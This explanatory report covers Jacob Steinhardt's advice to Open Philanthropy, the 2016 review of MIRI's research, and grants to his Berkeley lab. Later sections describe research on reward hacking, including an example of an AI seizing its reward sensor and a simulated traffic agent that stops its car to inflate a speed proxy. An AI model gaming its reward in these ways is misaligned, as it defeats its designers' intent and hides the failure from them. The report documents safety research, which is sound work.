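# Jacob Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy: his advice on AI safety grants and the grants to his Berkeley lab

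## How did Steinhardt come to advise Open Philanthropy, and on what?

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that has supported AI safety research since 2015. Steinhardt was advising it by spring 2015, while he was still a doctoral student, and from 2019 it also funded his Berkeley lab.

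Steinhardt studied at MIT and took his PhD in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang. On his Stanford homepage, *Jacob Steinhardt*, he gave his main interest as learning algorithms that are reliable and that people can easily reason about. He planned to work at Open Philanthropy and the AI company OpenAI after his PhD, then join Berkeley's statistics faculty in autumn 2019. He is now an associate professor at Berkeley and launched Transluce in October 2024, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

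Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was first called GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving, and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

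The organisation generally recommends grants for others to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current procedure. A staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a possible grantee, typically studies the proposal for one to three months, and writes up the case for it. If senior staff approve, the organisation recommends the grant to a funding partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff approved have gone through, so staff effectively make the decision. Outside scientists have no fixed role in this procedure. They influence grants by advising staff, who may ask them which kinds of research deserve money or, as in the 2016 review of MIRI's papers, how good a particular applicant's work is.

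### The argument with MIRI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led Open Philanthropy in these years, was at first sceptical about AI risk. In a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled feeling unqualified to judge the warnings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Few people with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and gathered from them that most of their colleagues had no interest in the question, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy therefore had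 no obvious experts to consult, and a graduate student who knew both current machine learning and MIRI's arguments could matter more to it than his rank would suggest.

Steinhardt was already one of the people Karnofsky talked to. On 27 October 2013, the two of them and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met MIRI's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky and its executive director Luke Muehlhauser. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), Karnofsky explains that he called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he did not really know what the strategy was.

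Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI would gather people who could work out the theory of safe AI themselves. Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers generally regarded reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He was unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and he questioned whether designers had to build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add its results, while starting from the ground up would take less research but much more outreach.

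They then argued about what could count as evidence that an AI is safe. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that approaches based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. When Yudkowsky worried about systems that simply keep whichever policy has worked best so far, Steinhardt objected that a system that did this blindly, without analyzing its own robustness, would not work well in the first place. Yudkowsky, who trusted a statistical guarantee only as far as its literal terms, answered that the difficulty was changes of context. He argued that ten thousand successes in simulation are weak evidence about one trial in the real world, because the real case does not come from the same distribution, and that an AI that rewrites its own code or becomes far more intelligent will no longer be operating under the conditions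 in which it was tested.

MIRI (2014) also published a list of the disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted. Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed his views poorly and supplied his own versions. He had given the example of an AI that optimises for smiling faces instead of human happiness and fills the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found that class of failure implausible. They also thought that a question-answering "oracle" was a relatively plausible design and that examining its internal state should not be too hard. They thought a plain English description of a problem was enough to recruit academics, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected MIRI to have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone.

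Steinhardt discussed persuasion again in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. According to the paraphrased notes (MIRI, 2014), he suggested that cultural distance may make it harder for MIRI to persuade other researchers than the length of its chains of reasoning does. He would start his own pitch with the harm done by badly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, then argue for the need to prevent unacceptable software errors. He and five co-authors published much the same argument two and a half years later.

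### What he told the funder in 2015

Karnofsky was meanwhile gathering advisors, at first to learn what a funder could achieve in the life sciences. His housemate, Amodei, was an informal scientific advisor to him. GiveWell announced in *Exploring life sciences funding* that it expected to retain five to ten part-time advisors at various career stages. In October 2014, Karnofsky (2014) reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that he was working with "a small team of junior scientific advisors", whom he did not name. Steinhardt may have been among them.

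He held the title by the following spring at the latest. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records two sessions with Karnofsky, on 21 March and 28 April, and lists Amodei and Steinhardt as "Scientific Advisor". Olah was a machine learning researcher who had worked at Google. Much of the conversation explains the field to an outsider, from supervised learning to the jobs machines might take over.

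Steinhardt's most distinctive contribution was to criticize how the field rewards its members. About a thousand people a year submitted papers to its two main conferences, where software often assigned a paper for review to the author of the most recent related work. Researchers therefore wrote defensively and stayed close to existing work. Reviewers expected every paper to beat a rival algorithm on some performance measure, but authors computed those measures so differently that readers often learned little from the comparisons. A student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, which discouraged both deep work and the slow work of building new datasets. Professors had the ideas but left the execution to students, so the professors' years of intuition went to waste.

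Several of the remedies in the notes would suit a philanthropist: fellowships for unusually thoughtful researchers, high-quality public datasets, a new institute with different incentives, and changes to peer review. The group also listed reducing the risks of AI among the goals that industry might neglect. They thought it was more important to get the field to think about its effects on society than to speed it up.

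On 19 August 2015 Muehlhauser, by then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked Steinhardt a narrower question about computer security. He wanted to know whether there was research that looked unimportant in the near term but would matter once AI was far more capable, and that might take decades, so that someone ought to start now. Steinhardt's answer, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), is mainly about formal verification, which means proving that an algorithm satisfies a stated requirement, or contract.

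Computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level contracts, for example that an algorithm cannot access information outside its permitted bounds or that a number stays within a range. A proof needs an exact statement, and researchers lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated real-world requirements such as "drives safely" exactly. Even simple contracts can fail through side-channel attacks. A proof describes an abstract model of the machine, and an attacker who measures something outside that model, such as how long a calculation takes, can learn a secret without breaking any rule the proof covers. As systems become more complicated and interact more with the world, it becomes harder to decide what the model must include, and the range of possible attacks widens. Steinhardt considered the problem of stating such contracts under-researched and expected others to take it up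 if someone developed new approaches. The problem is also part of his own research, since his homepage lists contracts for machine learning models as one of his three research directions.

He also saw a shortage of people in computer security, because excitement about machine learning was drawing researchers away, including the most gifted. He thought AI might strengthen attackers too. A small group of hackers can control only so many machines by hand, but software that learns about each system it enters would let them control many more, and more flexibly. Steinhardt's example was a hacked fleet of self-driving cars. An attacker can use a single command to make every car do the same thing, but an AI could give the cars different, coordinated tasks and cause more damage. Attackers who stole personal data on a large scale could also use AI to make sense of it and impersonate the victims. The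 notes end with names of people and projects to consult, but don't propose a grant.

His views went more directly into policy through Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a first, "shallow" investigation of the topic from the same year. The staff described Amodei and Steinhardt as their main advisors on it. They quoted Steinhardt on opaque automated systems like those behind the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in the US stock market. He warned that as such systems grow more complex, people may lose the ability to understand them or step in. The staff also credited him with an argument similar to one of their own, that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals.

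The staff took a list of research areas from the two advisors, including algorithms that learn values instead of having programmers write them in, systems that can detect when their predictions are unreliable, decisions that people can understand, better user interfaces, and performance that stays reliable when the context changes. The last is the difficulty Yudkowsky had pressed on Steinhardt in 2013, now recast as a topic for machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy's other sources included published conversations with the senior computer scientists Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell.

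### The case for making AI a priority

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year, and his argument relied heavily on the advisors' judgement. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

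Surveys of AI researchers supported the same conclusion, but Karnofsky distrusted them because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had been drafting a document on the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy invited three more early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and all six went on refining the draft. Karnofsky concluded that the list of problems was not clearly long, that many of them might share a solution, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' estimates implied a chance of at least 10%. He wrote that he could have settled on a much lower figure if they had named more problems or given lower odds.

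He acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. The three advisors were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that seeks to find how to do the most good with limited resources. They were junior and did not represent researchers at large, and he saw a risk in relying on them too heavily. He defended relying on them by citing their technical standing and the rarity of such detailed discussions. He had also shared his broad conclusions in confidence with a significant number of other researchers, and saw few signs that they found these conclusions unreasonable.

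That defence is only partly convincing. Karnofsky suspected that surveys attracted people who were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the same suspicion applies more strongly to friends from a community that had worried about AI for years. The core-problems document was unpublished when he wrote, and he chose not to discuss individual views, so an outsider could not check the reasoning or tell Steinhardt's estimate from the others'. Karnofsky conceded that a view based on undocumented conversations could not be highly convincing to readers.

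In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the cause was important, neglected and reasonably tractable. Tractability had been his main doubt, since work on such a distant technology might prove useless. He wrote that he had changed his mind because of the 10% estimate and further conversations about technical problems that researchers could work on now. Without a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he wrote, the cause would still have been a focus area but would have ranked lower. For 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time, with larger sums possible in later years.

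Weeks later, in June 2016, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt released a list of such technical problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It proposes five research problems, sorted by cause.

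Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. A system may cause damage that its objective does not account for (side effects), or it may find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). Karnofsky had given an example of reward hacking in May: a learning system that takes control of the sensor reporting its reward and sets it to the maximum. A third problem, scalable supervision, arises when the right objective takes too many resources to evaluate often, so the system must learn from sparse feedback. The remaining two concern the learning process: how a system can try new actions without taking disastrous ones, and how it can behave sensibly when conditions differ from those of its training. Reward hacking is similar to, but less extreme than, the smiling-faces example that Steinhardt and Amodei had found implausible in 2013. Announcing the paper in *Bringing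 Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground the concerns in actual machine learning research.

Karnofsky (2016) recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the same week, as evidence that the risks were tractable and as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation; MIRI (2016) later identified them as Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt. So people who had helped persuade Open Philanthropy that useful work existed had also written its best public description of that work. The paper could show other researchers what the problems were, but it was hardly an independent check on Open Philanthropy's judgement.

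### How long the role lasted

Steinhardt's title changed over the years. MIRI listed him only as a Stanford graduate student for the October 2013 meeting. Open Philanthropy called him a "Scientific Advisor" in spring 2015 and a "Science Advisor" that August, and Karnofsky was writing of "technical advisors" by May 2016. Steinhardt described the work on his homepage as part-time consulting.

The end of Steinhardt's advisory role is harder to date. *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, an undated biography from the Hertz Foundation, which awarded him a graduate fellowship in 2012, describes him as both an assistant professor at Berkeley and a technical advisor to the Open Philanthropy Project. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography of him as a 2023 fellow from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, describes his work for Open Philanthropy in the past tense, though that may refer only to his time there after his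 PhD. No public CV or announcement giving an end date has been found. If the Hertz biography was accurate when it appeared, he was still an advisor after he joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019, the year Open Philanthropy began funding his lab.

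## What did Steinhardt and the other advisors do in the 2016 review of MIRI?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked Steinhardt and three other technical advisors to read recent work by MIRI. Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant of $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered. The review is the best-documented case of the advisors influencing a grant. Open Philanthropy explained the decision at length because it had found MIRI's work hard to assess and expected other donors to want a frank opinion.

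### The research under review

Agent Foundations is the mathematical programme that MIRI took up when it turned to full-time technical research in 2013. One of its aims, according to MIRI's technical agenda, is to design an agent that will reliably pursue a given set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. MIRI calls this "highly reliable agent design". All the work the advisors reviewed falls under that heading and addresses two problems.

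The first is logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, nobody can calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable one a probability of 0, and the definition of pi already settles the digit. The theory in effect describes a reasoner who has finished all possible calculations, which no real machine can do.

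The other problem, reflective reasoning, concerns a computer system that has to reason about computations like its own. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to hand over control to an improved version of itself, which will act only on conclusions it can prove. The AI first needs to establish that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the AI must prove within that system that everything the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It shows that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI therefore cannot prove that all its successor's conclusions will be true, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

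### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute and to avoid older work on which Christiano, one of the four advisors, might have collaborated.

| Work | Problem | Who assessed it | Reception |
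|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Reflective reasoning | Two advisors, one outside reviewer | Technically impressive, according to the outside reviewer |
| Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two advisors, two outside reviewers | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisors, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
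| Garrabrant and colleagues, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisors, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| "Logical induction" (unpublished result) | Logical uncertainty | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, after a presentation | Left open until MIRI had written it up |

The four advisors were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei. Each of the first four papers went to two of them. Open Philanthropy did not say who read which, but if they shared the work evenly, Steinhardt read two. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The last result had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential at the time.

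Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safe AI, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Nick Beckstead, the grant investigator, questioned MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. Once the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors spent a day discussing them.

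Open Philanthropy wanted the outside academic reviewers to help it judge how much progress MIRI had made. It asked its advisors about MIRI's progress and also whether the research would do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The decision-makers had only the advisors' views, Dewey's study and their own judgement to help them answer the second question.

### What the reviewers concluded

The advisors and the academics broadly agreed that MIRI's progress was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy also asked the advisors to judge the output as a whole. It summed up their discussion by saying that the work was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years, which became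 the best-known line of the review. The advisors thought that a student with a supervisor would have produced substantially more.

The advisors generally did not believe that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to reach. The advisors agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

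Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative". Some advisors thought versions of MIRI's research direction could have significant value if pursued effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might simply understand them better.

### Why $500,000

If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. MIRI was spending roughly $2 million a year, and the extra money would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant mainly because of its reservations about Agent Foundations. Those reservations came out of the review in which the advisors took part, so their judgement directly affected the size of the grant.

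Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything at all had less to do with the papers. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, so the judgement could be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to support such unusual work. The grant would also add to the number and variety of people working on AI risk. MIRI had begun a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better. It had also written in depth about aligning an AI's values with human ones as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

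Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount that best signalled its attitude toward MIRI. This was similar to what it expected to give strong academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest.

Open Philanthropy also had complaints beyond the papers. MIRI's staff had little hands-on experience with machine learning, and Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced AI research. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

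### Steinhardt's own opinion

Nobody outside the process can tell what Steinhardt wrote in his reviews. Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers without names, and only three of the four advisors gave permission for theirs to appear, so his may not be among them. The "strong consensus" about deep learning summarizes the views of a group and doesn't show what he himself thought.

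He has, however, given his opinion of MIRI's research under his own name. In an online discussion in 2017, he wrote that he had followed MIRI since 2011 and had not found its arguments for specific research directions convincing, except for a brief period after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Many people had since tried to persuade him in many ways. He felt he understood Christiano's rival approach better, although he had spent more time on MIRI's. Some years later, in an exchange with MIRI's staff, he described himself as "more pessimistic than MIRI" about highly reliable agent design. He conceded that there was a selection effect, presumably that the people who join MIRI are those who believe in such work. He valued conceptual research for pointing to where problems might lie, but thought its ideas for fixing them were usually confused.

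These remarks came after the review, so they are evidence of his general attitude, not of the marks he gave in 2016. They fit the doubts he shared with MIRI in 2013 about whether logic-based approaches would scale up.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. It told Open Philanthropy beforehand that they probably lacked the time for the discussion they would need. Nate Soares, its executive director, gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would consider "Asymptotic Convergence" good on its own, and a 20% chance for "Inductive Coherence". If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about its progress, because they would have been lukewarm either way.

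In a fuller explanation that autumn, Soares agreed that the two papers were technically easy and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. They mattered to MIRI because their methods conflicted. In the pi example, a good reasoner should notice that about a tenth of the known digits are sevens, and expect the same of digits that nobody has computed. It should also respect logical relations between statements. The digit cannot be both 7 and 8, for example, so the probabilities of the ten possible digits must add up to 1. MIRI had found a simple way to learn each kind of pattern, but the obvious algorithm for either one ruled out the other. Seeing this was a key step towards logical induction, which handles both. MIRI had originally submitted the incompatibility as one of its most important results, but reviewers who read one paper at a time were likely to miss it.

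He called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication and took much of the blame for explaining MIRI's thinking badly. He was not surprised that Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt were unpersuaded, since MIRI had not talked much with them about the reasoning behind its agenda. He was surprised that Dewey was unpersuaded, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI who was also in the discussion, found this more worrying than the review itself. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, and thought a research group that could not convince someone like Dewey after 100 hours was unlikely to convince the wider field. But he too thought the graduate-student comparison was harsh, because the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work.

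Soares's account weakens the finding about progress more than the finding about relevance, because a result can be deeper than it looks and still have no use in a system built by deep learning.

### Dewey's essay and the choice of advisors

Open Philanthropy had promised to publish more of its reasoning about relevance. Dewey did so in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stressing that it gave only his own current thinking.

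He began with the best case he could make for MIRI's approach. People may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is capable enough, and even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, so they should work out the fundamentals first, as basic science has often done in other fields. Soares considered this a decent summary, and compared the mistakes he had in mind to a choice made in the C programming language in the early 1970s. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and that small decision was still causing security holes decades later.

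Dewey had two main doubts about whether the research would ever apply. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. And few AI researchers had become advocates of the work, even among thoughtful ones who cared about the risks. He therefore gave a mature version of the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming that they did little other alignment research. He cut this to 10% because he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve, an approach he took largely from Christiano.

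Dewey ranked the advisors among the best-qualified outsiders to assess MIRI, and wrote that their assessment was probably the biggest single piece of evidence behind his second doubt. He thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia did not explain the lack of interest, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and had praised some of them. But he noted as a counterexample that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good philosophy.

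Steinhardt joined the discussion below the essay, and one of his remarks led to the main objection to how Open Philanthropy chose its advisors. He said the argument against Christiano's approach that he found most sympathetic was that it resembled ordinary machine learning research, and so might fail for reasons in many people's "collective blind spot". Wei Dai, an independent writer on decision theory and AI safety, replied that this had not occurred to him, then looked at Open Philanthropy's recent grants. He found that all four advisors in the MIRI review either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to AI alignment based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and when Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have involved advisors who were similarly likely to be critical.

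Steinhardt answered for himself, not for Open Philanthropy. He was "pretty critical of deep learning", OpenAI's chosen approach, but still thought the grant to OpenAI was a good idea. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. But he agreed that the public explanation of the grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy, and that people were right to demand better. He was not sure that adding advisors from MIRI's side of the field was the solution. Dai responded by listing people outside MIRI's staff who knew its research, including Stuart Armstrong and Vladimir Slepnev.

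Dai's objection is strongest against the finding about relevance, the weakest part of the review, which came from people who mostly expected useful safety research to look like their own. The finding about progress has some independent support from the academics' opinions. Christiano's relative optimism shows that a preference for machine learning did not determine an advisor's opinion of MIRI, but it does not explain why Open Philanthropy had sceptics examine MIRI's assumptions and apparently did not do the same for OpenAI's.

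Dewey was still keen to support some of MIRI's work, because a 10% chance of its being useful was enough for him and other funders were unlikely to step in. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. A commenter in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a separate thread about the essay, quoted a similar argument from August 2017 that MIRI's research was useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

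### The renewal in 2017

Later that year Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The average of $1.25 million a year was not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that had been unfinished in 2016. The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding both in the field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had made several more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

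The advisors had not been won over, and on balance their opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. But it now had a much stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. The advisors' scepticism had kept the first grant small, but it did not prevent the second. The renewal also supports part of Dai's complaint, since praise from another machine learning researcher persuaded Open Philanthropy. Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable, and he conceded.

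MIRI has since turned away from Agent Foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares came to regard their past alignment research as a failure. MIRI's leaders had the money to fund technical safety research but decided it was not worth funding, because they thought it could not produce results soon enough to change humanity's chances of survival. They also did not adopt the advisors' preference for safety research tied closely to machine learning.

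## What has Open Philanthropy paid for at Steinhardt's lab?

Between December 2019 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended five grants totaling $5,296,157 for Steinhardt's work at Berkeley. About three quarters of the money was for computing, and most of the rest was for graduate students.

| Date | Amount | Length | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $1,111,000 | Three years | UC Berkeley | Students working on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas of machine learning |
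| August 2021 | $53,983 | Two years | UC Berkeley | Developing a course on forecasting |
| March 2022 | $1,443,540 | Three years | Hofvarpnir Studios | Building and maintaining a computing cluster for the lab |
| November 2022 | $100,000 | Not published | Jacob Steinhardt | Running the lab |
| May 2025 | $2,587,634 | Three years | UC Berkeley | Buying computing |

The total depends on an inference about one grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) presents the latest grant as a successor to Open Philanthropy's "March 2022 support", but doesn't identify that support. The only published grant that seems to fit is in Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). That grant went to an outside organisation, not to Berkeley. Without that grant, the total would be $3,852,617.

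Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, could also use the lab's 2022 cluster, and other Berkeley affiliates can use the computing that the 2025 grant paid for. The table leaves out $100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a forecasting benchmark, because the money went to the lab's partner, the Forecasting Research Institute.

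### What each kind of money does

Steinhardt had just joined the Berkeley faculty when the first grant came. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes a grant of about $370,000 a year to let him fund students. Doctoral students do much of the research in a machine learning lab, and their professor usually has to find outside money for their pay and tuition. Without it, students often have to teach, which leaves them less time for research. The grant covered work on robustness (reliability under changed conditions), aggregating preferences (combining the wishes of people who disagree) and "other areas of machine learning", so Steinhardt had a good deal of freedom.

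Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey as the grant investigator. It did not publish a budget, the number of students or an account of the results. It gave its reasons for the grant in a few lines, compared with many pages on its smaller 2016 grant to MIRI.

The $100,000 for running the lab went to Steinhardt personally. Open Philanthropy called it "operational support" and gave no breakdown. Such funding typically pays for administrative help and other costs that research grants seldom cover.

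Computing became the largest expense because experiments on large AI models need many specialised chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* argues that such models are so expensive and cumbersome to run that many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety research. The centre, a San Francisco nonprofit, lends academics time on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. Open Philanthropy had the same concern. A draft of its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* encouraged applicants to ask for more computing than academics normally do, and limited universities' overhead charges to 10% of a project's direct costs.

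Open Philanthropy has not explained why it chose to fund computing for Steinhardt's lab, but the reason may be the kind of research the lab does. Steinhardt wants to know which faults get worse as AI systems become more capable. This requires training or running models of several sizes and repeating the experiment on each, so the cost rises much faster than it would for a study of a single model. Funding more students would not help much without computers to run these experiments.

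The two computing grants also look like one continuing commitment. The first would have run out around March 2025, two months before the second, which is nearly 80% larger. The first paid for machines and maintenance. Good Ventures doesn't specify whether the lab will use the second to buy hardware or rent computing time.

### One paper and what followed

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is one of the few papers that can be tied to this money with any confidence. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, but no particular grant. The paper came out in January 2022, before the cluster grant, so the 2019 grant is the most likely source.

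The paper is about reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Researchers had collected many anecdotes of it, but nobody had studied systematically when it happens. Pan and his co-authors used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. They built four simulated environments and gave each a "true" reward, which measured what the designers wanted. They then trained agents on a total of nine flawed substitutes, or proxy rewards. They also made the agents more or less capable by changing the size of the model, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how much noise there was in its observations.

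In one environment, cars merge onto a motorway and the agent controls some of the traffic. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. A small model merges its car as intended. A larger model stops its car on the slip road, so it never arrives, but the average speed rises because the other cars don't have to slow down for it.

For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the agents passed some threshold of capability, which the paper calls a phase transition. Anyone who had tested only the weaker agents would have seen no sign of trouble. The paper therefore proposes that researchers also work on detecting when an agent has begun to behave abnormally, and it provides some simple detectors as a starting point.

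The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real systems go wrong. The experiments do show that a harmless flaw in a reward can become harmful, sometimes abruptly, as a system becomes more capable.

Later work has carried the question over to language models, which companies train partly on people's judgements of their answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets out what happens when the reward model is slightly wrong. It writes the reward for an answer as

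r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is some irrelevant feature that people's judgements happened to favour, such as a confident tone, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the reward tracks what matters. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means that the model may move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. The factor splits into exp(αq/λ), which favours acceptable answers, and exp((1 − α)s/λ), which favours confident ones. Harder optimisation strengthens both. If confident answers are more often wrong, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the paper constructs a case in which training makes acceptable answers rarer although the reward had looked like a good predictor.

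This shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Steinhardt is still working on measurement through Transluce, which has used its tools for monitoring AI agents to study reward hacking.

### How the grants compare with others at Berkeley

Open Philanthropy has given CHAI more than three times as much as it has given Steinhardt's lab, but CHAI is a centre with many professors, several of them at other universities. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre in 2016 and renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years.

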